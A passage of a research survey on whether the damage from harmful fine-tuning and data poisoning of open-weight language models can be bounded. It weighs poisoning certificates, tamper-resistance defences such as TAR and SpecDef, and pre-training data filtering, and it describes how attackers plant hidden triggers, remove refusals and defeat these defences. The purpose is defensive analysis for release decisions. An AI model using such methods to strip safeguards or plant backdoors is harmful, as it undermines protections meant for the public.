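This bound applies to any outcome that a person could check in the finished model, including misbehaviour on a trigger that the attacker chose before training. It also applies to the average of a damage measure J that runs from 0 to 1. If J averages 0.001 over clean training runs and ε = 0.5, changing 10 records can raise that average to at most 0.15.

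However, the developer needs to know how clean training behaves. An outcome with a probability of 0.0001 would appear about once in 10,000 runs, and nobody could afford to fine-tune a large language model that many times to measure it. Average damage is easier to estimate, but unless it is very low, multiplying it will give a bound too high to be useful.

The bound also requires very strong privacy if the budget is large. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger during pre-training. To keep the factor below 10 for that many changes, ε would have to be about 0.009 or less. Developers usually get a smaller ε by adding more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

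Another option is to train normally and add noise to the model's answers. The amount of noise depends on how much one record could change the answer, and developers usually have to assume the largest possible change. Sosnin and colleagues used Abstract Gradient Training to show that many answers would change much less. On the film reviews and two other small tasks, they kept accuracy close to the noise-free level with values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed. If a model generated text this way, each noisy token would weaken the privacy guarantee, so a long answer would have a much weaker guarantee than a single label.

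### Guarantees about prompts and outputs

Some recent work gives language models guarantees that could pass for poisoning certificates but concern something other than the possible datasets.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how many safety examples get worse during fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with a safe answer, and the model's loss on that answer should not rise by more than a threshold τ. Their constraint is

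share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than τ ≤ α

with τ = 0.1 and α = 5% in the main experiments. Limiting only the average could hide serious failures. If the loss rises by 1.5 on six examples out of a hundred and stays the same on the others, the average rise is just 0.09, but 6% of the examples have become much worse.

At each training step, the method checks whether the planned update would bring the model too close to breaking the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee requires exact calculations over all the safety examples, but in practice Entesari and Fazlyab estimate the results from small batches and acknowledge that sampling noise can then lead to violations of the constraint.

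They tested the method on tasks in which 5% to 50% of the training examples were harmful. Fine-tuned with it to classify film reviews, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 31% of test prompts when 5% of the data were harmful, and to 34% when half were. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 43% and 55%.

The constraint preserves whatever safety the model had at the start. In the same task with half the data harmful, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 78% of the prompts with the constraint, compared with 79% before the task began and 91% after ordinary fine-tuning.

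A hosted service could apply this method to any upload, even one written entirely by an attacker, which is an advantage over the poisoning certificates. But the method covers much less than they do. It controls only the loss on a fixed list of safe answers during the current run, and it provides no bound on other prompts, such as those with a hidden trigger. An attacker who has the weights could also fine-tune the model without it.

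*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of a finished model's outputs. A second model, called a guardrail, gives each answer a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers use the scores from a sample of prompts to calculate an upper limit on the average risk, which holds with a chosen level of confidence.

For example, if the average score on 500 prompts is 0.04, one of the paper's two formulas gives 95% confidence that the true average is below about 0.065. A larger sample would bring this limit closer to 0.04.

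The system is also meant to lower the risk. It checks each claim as the model writes it, and goes back and tries again if the guardrail rejects the claim. In tests with jailbreak prompts, the measured risk stayed below the target of 0.10 in every certified setting.

This guarantee holds only if future prompts resemble the sample, and it depends on the guardrail's judgement of what is harmful. It covers one model with fixed weights, so if a customer fine-tunes that model, the old limit does not apply to the new weights and the developer has to collect new scores. A provider could do this for every customer's model, but would probably still miss hidden triggers.

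### Which fine-tuning settings do the certificates fit?

All the dataset certificates assume that the training procedure is fixed and that the attacker can change only a limited number of examples. Neither assumption holds with open weights, because the attacker can change any number of examples and train without a vote, clipped gradients or added noise.

A hosted fine-tuning service controls the training, but a malicious customer still writes the whole upload. If the provider splits the upload into shards and trains a model on each, every shard contains the attacker's data, so all the models may vote for the harmful answer. Differential privacy at ε = 0.5 guarantees only that an upload of 100 records raises the probability of a harmful outcome by at most a factor of e⁵⁰, which is too weak a bound to be useful.

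Abstract Gradient Training would still produce a box, since clipping limits how far each step can move the weights. But the box has to include every model that the provider's procedure can produce, and some of those may be known to be harmful. Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's own service removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Any correct upper bound on the damage from that procedure, with the same freedom to choose the data, would have been high. To get a low bound, the provider would have to change the procedure or accept fewer kinds of data.

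The certificates fit better when many people contribute to one dataset and the developer runs the training, as with preference ratings from a large group of annotators or a shared model that a company retrains on its users' feedback. They also suit an honest customer of a hosted service who has collected some examples from the web and cannot check them all. Voting is the most practical choice when the model only picks a tool or a label, because separately trained models can then give the same complete answer.

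In these settings, the budget should usually count contributors instead of examples, since one dishonest annotator could supply thousands of ratings. A developer who uses voting can do this by putting all of each contributor's data in the same shard. The vote of 35 to 10 would then withstand 12 dishonest contributors, no matter how much data each supplied. The developer would also have to prevent one attacker from registering as 13 different contributors.

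## Does the way training moves the weights set a limit on the damage?

Certificates against poisoned data give no useful protection against an attacker who writes the whole dataset. That attacker still has to train the model, and training moves the weights only a small distance at a time, in directions that lower the loss. This might limit how much safety a model can lose, or at least how quickly.

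### Why random changes to the weights should do little harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study what happens close to the starting weights. They score a model by the average log-probability it assigns to a set of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. Let Δu be the drop in this score when fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ. If the model matched the ideal answers perfectly at the start, then for small changes

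Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. The formula has no term proportional to Δθ because the model starts at its best possible score, where the slope is zero.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, with F equal to 0 along the first and 8 along the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 adds no penalty, while changing the second by the same amount adds a penalty of ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04.

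Safety seems to depend on relatively few sensitive directions like the second. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

If only a few directions matter, a random change should nearly always miss them. Suppose d of a model's n directions are equally sensitive and the rest don't matter. Springer and colleagues prove a result implying that a small random change does, on average, d/n as much damage as a change of the same length along a sensitive direction. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 8 billion, the random change does one eight-millionth as much damage on average.

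Fine-tuning on everyday instructions noticeably weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The reasoning above implies that such fine-tuning should be almost harmless, so it must be incomplete.

### How curvature bends training towards the sensitive directions

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the fine-tuning loss rather than moving the weights at random. The gradient changes as the weights move, so even if training avoids the sensitive directions at first, it may turn towards them later.

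Suppose the toy model's fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, where x and y are the changes in its first and second weights. At the start the loss slopes only along x, so training leaves y alone. Once x has grown, the −xy term means that raising y also lowers the loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The damage is then

½ × 8 × (t²/2)² = t⁴

The damage rises from 0.0001 at t = 0.1 to 0.0016 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplied it by 16.

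Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. The main term in the minimum damage is γ²t⁴/8, where γ measures how strongly the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights into sensitive directions. This could explain why safety seems to fail suddenly, since t⁴ stays tiny for a while and then rises steeply.

The law applies only under what the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition. The condition requires that safety depend on a few sharply curved directions, that the first gradient have almost no component along them, and that the curvature push the weights into them with a strength of at least γ. The proof also treats training as continuous movement instead of a series of steps, and assumes that the starting model gives ideal answers (a weaker assumption also works but adds some complexity).

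Under this law's conditions, a dataset does at least a certain amount of harm and may do far more. The law therefore gives another lower bound on the worst case W, so a developer can't use it as a safety guarantee.

Even the minimum is less well supported than the abstract suggests. The proof subtracts an error that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is very small. If the main term is t⁴ and the error could be as large as 0.1t³, the guaranteed damage is above zero only once t passes 0.1. The approximations behind the law hold only while t is small, so the law needs a range of t that is large enough for the main term to exceed the error but small enough for the approximations to hold. The paper doesn't show that any real model has such a range.

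The quadratic formula could in principle give an upper bound too. If λ is the largest curvature in F and training moves the weights a distance of at most r, the damage is at most ½λr² plus an error that grows as r³. A hosted service could limit r by clipping gradients and allowing few steps, but the bound also requires a limit on the error, which is hard to establish for a language model. The bound would cover only the average score on a chosen set of answers, so it could miss a hidden trigger. An attacker with open weights could also ignore the limit on r.

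### What the experiments tested

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* do not track damage over time, so they do not test the fourth-power growth. Springer and colleagues also did not measure the curvature push γ, because calculating it for a language model takes too much computation.

They did check whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. Using 100 safe answers, they estimated F for each block of weights after compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each answer supplies one gradient, as in the paper's definition, the estimate can have at most 100 directions with any curvature, whatever the model.

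A more useful test was whether the formula could identify damaging datasets. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, then used the quadratic formula to calculate an overlap score from each model's actual change in weights. They compared this score with the harmfulness of the model's answers, rated from 1 to 5.

When training updated all the weights, the overlap score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones. It missed the hundred Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected by gradient matching, which raised both models' harmfulness to about 3.7. With low-rank adaptation, the score showed no clear relationship with harm.

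The results also cast some doubt on the paper's description of safety loss as inevitable. Low-rank training on a hundred school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63, but Llama's stayed at about 1.1. This difference fits the theory if γ is small for Llama, but checking that requires measuring γ.

### Making harmful training slower

A developer might accept that harmful training will succeed eventually and try to make it take longer. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to do this. Trapping the attacker at weights with a high loss is impractical because such traps are rare and hard to find. Moving the model further from harmful weights has not worked well because a pre-trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

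High curvature forces the attacker to use a small learning rate. Suppose the loss on harmful data is ½Lx², where x is the distance from the attacker's goal and L is the curvature. The gradient is Lx, so one step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηL)x. Training therefore diverges if the learning rate is above 2/L. If L is 100, a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the goal in one step, but a rate of 0.03 turns x into −2x, doubling the distance with every step.

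For losses in general, L is the smoothness constant, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. If the loss is convex, the best methods that use only gradients get within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2LR²/ε) − 1

steps, where R is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. With R = 1 and ε = 0.02, this is 9 steps when L is 1 and 999 steps when L is 10,000. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by roughly 100. For ordinary gradient descent on a non-convex loss, the corresponding formula grows with L², but it covers only reaching a point where the loss is nearly flat.

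These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough. The hardest losses require about that many, but an attacker may face an easier one, so raising L to 10,000 does not prove that every attack will take 999 steps.

Rosati and colleagues introduce SpecDef, a method that raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. For example, a model that computes 1 × 3 × x gives the same answers when rewritten as 0.001 × 3,000 × x. But adding 0.001 to the first factor then doubles the output, instead of increasing it by 0.1%. As a result, training diverges at a learning rate that previously worked.

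In a real network, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch an input. Even when α was a billion, the model's scores on the reported ability tests changed by at most one point.

With α at 10,000, retraining a Llama model with 8 billion weights on biology questions broke down at all five learning rates tested. Rosati and colleagues count a run as broken when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubles. They treat this as a success for the defence because the attacker wants a working model.

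SpecDef obstructs fine-tuning on every subject, including the legitimate uses that are a main reason for releasing weights. It also makes the gradients larger, so it can speed up an attack if α is too low. On gpt-oss-20b with α at 1,000, one attack ended after about 16 steps with 67% accuracy, compared with 580 steps and 61% for the undefended model. However, at least one of the runs had broken down.

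The more basic limit is that SpecDef does not stop an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who understands the defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. In their test on a small model, undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000 and 10 times as large when it was 10 million, so a hundredfold increase in α raised the required size only two and a half times. At the higher setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

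The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these methods can help prevent accidental removal of safeguards and can deter attackers with little computing power, but can't guarantee protection against well-resourced attackers.

### Resistance that depends on the learning rate

Older defences can also appear to slow an attacker if the evaluator tests only one learning rate. Rosati and colleagues attacked several models by training them on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They stopped each run when the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, or after 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

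| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps, 61% | 510 steps, 47% | 510 steps, 31% |
| 0.000005 | 30 steps, 65% | 40 steps, 63% | 126 steps, 61% |
| 0.00001 | 20 steps, 63% | 30 steps, 63% | 66 steps, 64% |
| 0.00003 | 10 steps, 61% | 33 steps, 65% | 66 steps, 62% |

TAR appears to hold at the lowest learning rate, where the model rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps.

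The attack at the lowest learning rate may have failed only because it ended too soon. How far training moves the weights depends roughly on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and this product was about 0.0005 in that run and 0.0006 in the one that succeeded.

TAR made the attack several times longer at every setting. But the attacker chooses the learning rate, and an extra 50 to 100 steps take a trivial amount of compute. TamperBench's search over training settings also found settings that overcame TAR, and other independent re-tests of safeguards have had similar results.

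### Removing knowledge before training

Defences such as TAR modify a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the material out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to 8% or 9% of the documents. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the last phase of pre-training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

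They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that the models could improve during this training but stayed well below the unfiltered model. The post-training defences the researchers compared were less than a tenth as resistant.

The attack is still cheap. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the whole attack needs roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about nine hours, for less than $20 at an illustrative $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms.

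They expect the data to be the larger obstacle, and suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training documents. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that nobody really understands how the effort put into a harmful dataset relates to how well it works.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding Circuit Breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject, prevented the models from answering well with the passage. But no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

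O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering limits capability more than propensity because precise facts come from a small part of the training data.

### Later tests of filtering

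The kind of data the attacker uses may matter more than the amount. In the February tests by Rosati and colleagues, training at a learning rate of 0.00003 raised the strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model's WMDP-Bio score from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. Each step used six questions, so this took fewer than 800 questions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the score reached only 48% after 510 steps.

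A few hundred questions didn't necessarily restore what the filter had removed. The model trained on questions from the same test that measured its recovery, so it may partly have learned how to answer such questions. O'Brien and colleagues worried about this kind of shortcut and also used a format without answer options. Even so, the 10,000 steps in the original tests measure the model's resistance to one kind of dataset, not the fewest steps any attack would need.

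Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but altered the path training would take. The rewriting needs no data and very little compute.

After 293 training updates, the rewritten filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model as released and 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Filtering may therefore have kept some of its advantage, but three runs per model are too few to be sure.

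Rewriting the unfiltered model in a form that trains slowly increased the updates it needed from 125 to 225 before it got 60% of its training questions right. The filtered model, in its original form, needed 150. An unfiltered model could therefore look more resistant than a filtered one, even though it had lost none of its knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once evaluators allow for this effect. That inference seems too strong, because the runs were short and used the simplest form of gradient descent, and especially because a gap remained on new questions. But their results show that the form in which a developer happens to release the weights can account for much of a measured difference.

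In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to strengthen filtering. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with up to about a billion weights on the rest. Every 50 steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

With filtering alone, an attacker needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to make the largest model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model. With the extra suppression, the attacker needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The increase was only threefold for the smallest model, so the benefit of suppression may keep growing with model size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training.

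The 100,000 tokens are not directly comparable with the 300 million that the Deep Ignorance models withstood, because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery. A claim that filtering withstands a certain number of tokens means little without those details.

### Can a bound on cost replace a bound on damage?

In principle it can, for attackers with limited resources. Let C(s) be the lowest cost at which any attack could produce a damage score of s or more. If a developer proves that C(s) is greater than c, then

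W(c) < s

because no attacker with resources c can reach s. For example, proof that a harm score of 0.5 costs at least $1 million would guarantee that anyone with less money stays below 0.5. This would be a real upper bound on damage, and probably a more useful one than a limit for attackers with unlimited resources.

The published measurements do not set an upper limit on the damage. TAR fails after 126 steps, which shows that an attacker needs at most 126 steps and so gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of one attack, but another attack may succeed in fewer.

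Rosati and colleagues distinguish certificates that cover one specified attack from robust certificates, which cover every attack in a family. Only a robust certificate can bound W(c), and its family has to include everything the attacker has the resources to do, such as changing the learning rate or rewriting the weights before fine-tuning.

They also prove that removing information is not enough for such a certificate. Suppose a model outputs a·x, the correct answer is x, and x is always 1 or −1. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

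A real certificate would have to limit how much progress any allowed attack could make at every point in training. Rosati and colleagues list some of the requirements, including limits on step size and control over how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes as it learns. Neither SpecDef nor filtering provides such a limit against an informed attacker.

The minimum number of training steps would also have to hold for every route to the harmful behaviour. Kuo and colleagues showed that some attacks involve no fine-tuning, and the minimum would not limit those.

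## What decisions can such bounds justify?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually has some results from searches for damaging fine-tuning datasets, a comparison with other models and perhaps a certificate for a narrower setting. Making a decision from this evidence requires further assumptions, and people who disagree about a release often disagree about these assumptions.

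### What a release decision assumes

Suppose a red team fine-tunes a model for harm, its worst version gets a low damage score, and the developer concludes that publishing the weights is safe. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The damage measure tracks real harm.
2. The admissible set contains the datasets that real attackers could use.
3. The training procedures in the test are at least as effective as the ones attackers will use.
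4. The search came close to the worst case for those datasets and procedures.
5. The resulting level of damage is acceptable.

A developer who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, can be only 59% sure that all five are true. Most kinds of evidence bear on only one or two of the premises.

| Evidence | Premise it bears on | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
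|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset that causes serious damage | Acceptable damage, which it can refute | The worst case is at least this bad | No dataset is worse |
| A search that finds little damage | Strength of the search, but only weakly | The attacks tried did not work | No attack will work |
| Recovery of abilities planted in test models | Strength of the search | The method finds abilities hidden in similar ways | The method would find every ability, or predict what new data could teach |
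| An attack by a well-equipped internal team | Realistic training | Attackers with the same tools and data could do at least this much | Attackers with other tools could do no more |
| An estimate of what harmful data cost | Realistic datasets | Attackers with less money would struggle to copy those data | No cheaper data would work |
| A comparison with human experts | Damage measure | The model is better or worse than experts at the tasks tested | The model would or would not help in a real attack |
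| A certificate against poisoned data | Strength of the search, which it replaces | Changing k examples cannot cause more than the stated damage | An attacker who writes all the data faces the same limit |
| A comparison with existing models | Acceptable damage | The release would add little to what attackers already have | The total risk is acceptable |

Many capability tests cover skills that an attack would need, so a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Doing well on OpenAI's hacking tests would not prove that a model had reached the company's High level, as Wallace and colleagues note, but doing poorly strongly suggests that the model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own. A high score therefore means only that the developer can't rule out danger, while a low score would rule out danger if the developer also knew that no attacker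 could raise the score.

The premises about data and training depend on who the attacker is. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety commitments appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a fairly concrete description of attackers who try to steal a model's weights. It covers groups comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That budget is similar to the low end of what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A description of attackers who fine-tune a model would also have to cover their data and knowledge of machine learning, which money alone doesn't determine.

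No experiment can show what level of damage is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Two people could agree on the exact value of W and still disagree about a release because they had different harms in mind.

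### Why high and low scores justify different decisions

Let s be the damage score at which a release becomes unacceptable, and L the highest score that a search has found. The worst-case score W is at least L. If L is above s, so is W, and no later result can reverse this. If L is below s, W could be above or below s.

A high score can justify withholding a model or adding safeguards even if the search was crude. The developer only has to check that a real attacker could carry out the attack and that the score reflects real harm. The second check matters a lot when the score measures compliance. Attackers can make nearly any current open-weight model stop refusing, so a rule that forbade release for that reason alone would forbid nearly all open releases. It makes more sense to assume that the refusals will disappear and ask what the model could then do.

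A low score can justify a release only together with an argument that the search would probably have found a problem if there was one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that some feasible attack would make its model dangerous. If its search finds nothing, and such a search would have exposed a dangerous model with probability q, the remaining chance of danger is

0.2 × (1 − q) / (0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8)

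With q = 0.9, this is about 2.4%, but with q = 0.3 it is about 15%, so the failed search has changed very little. The same low score supports very different decisions depending on q, yet developers usually publish the score without an estimate of q.

A developer could estimate q by hiding dangerous abilities in copies of its model, having a separate team search for them, and counting how often the team succeeds. The earlier experiments with locked models suggest that this estimate would probably be too high, but it would still be better than leaving q unstated.

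OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It repeats this in its Frontier Governance Framework, but adds that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a new threshold. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI has separate reasons to think its evaluations came close to drawing out the model's full abilities.

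### Can a safety margin cover what the search missed?

A developer could allow for an incomplete search by adding a margin m and releasing the model only if

L + m < s

A margin of m works when the search falls short of the worst case by less than m. Published results show how large m might have to be. Suppose the limit is 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale and the margin is 0.2, so a model passes if its worst known score is below 0.3. The model defended by SEAM would have passed after Kuo and colleagues' five random attacks, which succeeded on 22% of requests, but 96 attacks succeeded on 93%. Qwen3-8B with the Booster defence would also have passed on its score of 0.07 in the restricted test, but it scored at least 0.82 without restrictions.

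Rejecting both models would require a margin of at least 0.43. Only models scoring below 0.07 could then pass, which would exclude almost every model in the published tests.

The two failures also had different causes. The search against SEAM was too small, so a margin is a reasonable response. The restricted test of Booster assumed an attacker with little harmful data and few training steps. If real attackers can use more, the developer should test against those attackers, because a test of the wrong threat gives no sensible basis for choosing a margin.

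A safety margin would be easier to defend if it were based on how accurate the developer's past estimates were. Under the EU Code, the margin must account for uncertainties such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under-elicitation means failing to bring out the full extent of what a model can do. Suppose a developer estimated the worst-case score for 19 past models, and an independent team later attacked each model harder. For each model, the developer records the gap, which is how much higher the team's score was than its own estimate. If the next model is like the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its gap will be the largest of the 20, so a margin equal to the largest past gap would be enough about 95% of the time.

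This calculation has two problems. The second team's score is itself a lower bound, so the margin covers only what that team could find. New models and attacks may also differ from earlier ones, especially when the field is changing quickly. But developers could start collecting the necessary data now, and even a short record would be more informative than a margin chosen by intuition.

Test scores are also an awkward unit for a margin, because ten extra points on a biology quiz do not correspond to any fixed amount of help for an attacker. A model that gains only a few points might go from failing at a crucial step to succeeding.

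OpenAI describes a non-numerical version of the same idea in its Frontier Governance Framework. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it sometimes treated the model as having done so, even without direct evidence. For a closed model, this usually leads to stronger safeguards. Few safeguards on an open-weight model would survive fine-tuning, so the same caution would often mean not publishing the weights. Developers of open models therefore have a stronger incentive to decide that they can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

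### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with other models and tools. Absolute risk is the risk from the model's abilities, regardless of what else is available. A release can have low marginal risk but high absolute risk if equally dangerous models are already public.

A good argument for considering marginal risk is that if attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, withholding another prevents little harm and gives up its benefits. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public.

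The test becomes a problem when many developers apply it in turn. On a capability scale where 60 points is dangerous, the best open model might score 40. If each developer then releases a model that scores only three points higher than the best one available, the seventh release reaches 61, although no developer made a large advance and each could truthfully report that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

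The pattern depends on a baseline that changes with every release. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this by measuring how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Other developers' releases don't change that baseline, so seven small steps add up to one large step.

Official commitments also use moving baselines. Developers that sign the EU Code promise to protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable for a single model, since a thief could download the better one instead. The exemption also means that each strong open release reduces the number of closed models that signatories have to protect.

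OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own marginal-risk clause, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, the change is announced publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to meet with an open-weight model, because an attacker could remove the better safeguards too.

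Thinking Machines Lab's view that not advancing dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient" resembles OpenAI's warning but leads to a different test. The company also checked Inkling's ease of use, including how customisable it is and how it handles images and audio. These checks can reveal dangers that test scores miss, but they still concern only what Inkling adds, and the company supported its decision by pointing out that models at least as strong could already be downloaded. A series of releases could pass all these checks and still reach a dangerous level.

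A more cautious policy would set a fixed ceiling on absolute risk and test the marginal risk of models below it. The hard case is a model above the ceiling when a rival has already published an equivalent one. Withholding the second model would then prevent less harm, but it might be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune than the first, and its developer would have to show that it was neither.

### The case for openness

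The decision to release a model's weights also depends on the benefits, which a bound on damage doesn't measure. Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights let people who do the work shape their own models, let others inspect a developer's training choices, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies. OpenAI makes a similar case in a 2026 policy statement, objecting to safety policy becoming "open-weights policy by another name". It argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and that some users need to run models locally for security or data protection.

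Both companies have a commercial interest in this debate, but some of the benefits are easy to verify. Thinking Machines Lab credits access to open weights for the discovery that refusal training is shallow and easy to remove, which developers of closed models also needed to know. Defenders also fine-tune models. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned one to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

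Some of these benefits don't require releasing the most capable models. Much of the research on fine-tuning attacks uses models with fewer than ten billion weights, which are less dangerous and cost less to study. The strongest reason to publish a very capable model is probably that some users need its full ability and cannot send their data to somebody else's servers.

Developers that don't publish a model's weights can usually still offer some other form of access, such as hosted fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines Lab, which runs such a service, hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness. If that is right, a developer choosing between the two should weigh the extra danger of publishing against only the benefits that hosting can't provide, such as offline use and independence from the provider.

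### Publishing the weights or hosting the fine-tuning

A developer that publishes weights needs an argument that covers every dataset and procedure an attacker might use. A hosted service has an easier problem because it sees each dataset D and holds the fine-tuned model. It can measure J(A(θ₀, D)) before giving the customer access, so it doesn't need to know the maximum over all of 𝒟.

The test still has to measure the relevant behaviour, and it could miss harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. An attacker could also get past it by trying repeatedly. Suppose the provider's test misses 5% of harmful models and each attempt is independent. An attacker who submits 14 different datasets then has about a 51% chance of getting at least one harmful model through. The provider can lower this chance by verifying customers' identities and suspending accounts after a failed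 test, but these measures would not stop someone who had the model's weights.

Hosting also makes mistakes easier to correct. The provider can monitor how customers use their models and withdraw a model when it discovers a problem. This ends the attacker's access, though harm already done may be permanent. If the model has been published, its developer can take down its own copy and warn people, but others can keep using the copies they downloaded. Hosting loses this advantage if the weights leak.

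Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing models in stages, such as limited access for defenders, fine-tuning for vetted users and monitored public access, with open weights as a possible last step. At each stage, the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each move or how to measure whether society's defences are ready.

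The early stages can produce useful evidence about accidental damage, because the provider sees what real customers upload and how their models change. They provide less evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who expects the weights to become public in a few months has good reason to wait for a version that nobody monitors. A period without incidents on the hosted service is therefore only weak evidence that publication is safe.

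### What a bound on datasets does not cover

Even an exact value for W would not cover everything an attacker can do with published weights, because W covers only training on a dataset and an attacker can also edit the weights directly. For example, researchers found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which someone with the weights can remove without further training.

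A search engine, better task-planning software or a team of cooperating AI agents can make a model more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. OpenAI says it treats any one-time evaluation as a lower bound because such tools keep improving.

Training methods will improve as well, so a bound that depends on an attacker's budget will gradually become outdated. Suppose a developer proves today that no attack costing less than $800,000 can make its model dangerous. If the cost of the best attack halves every year, an attacker will need only $100,000 in three years. The hosted service could repeat its analysis each year and change its rules. The published model will remain available to future attackers, so its developer would have to estimate how low the cost might fall while the model is still worth attacking.

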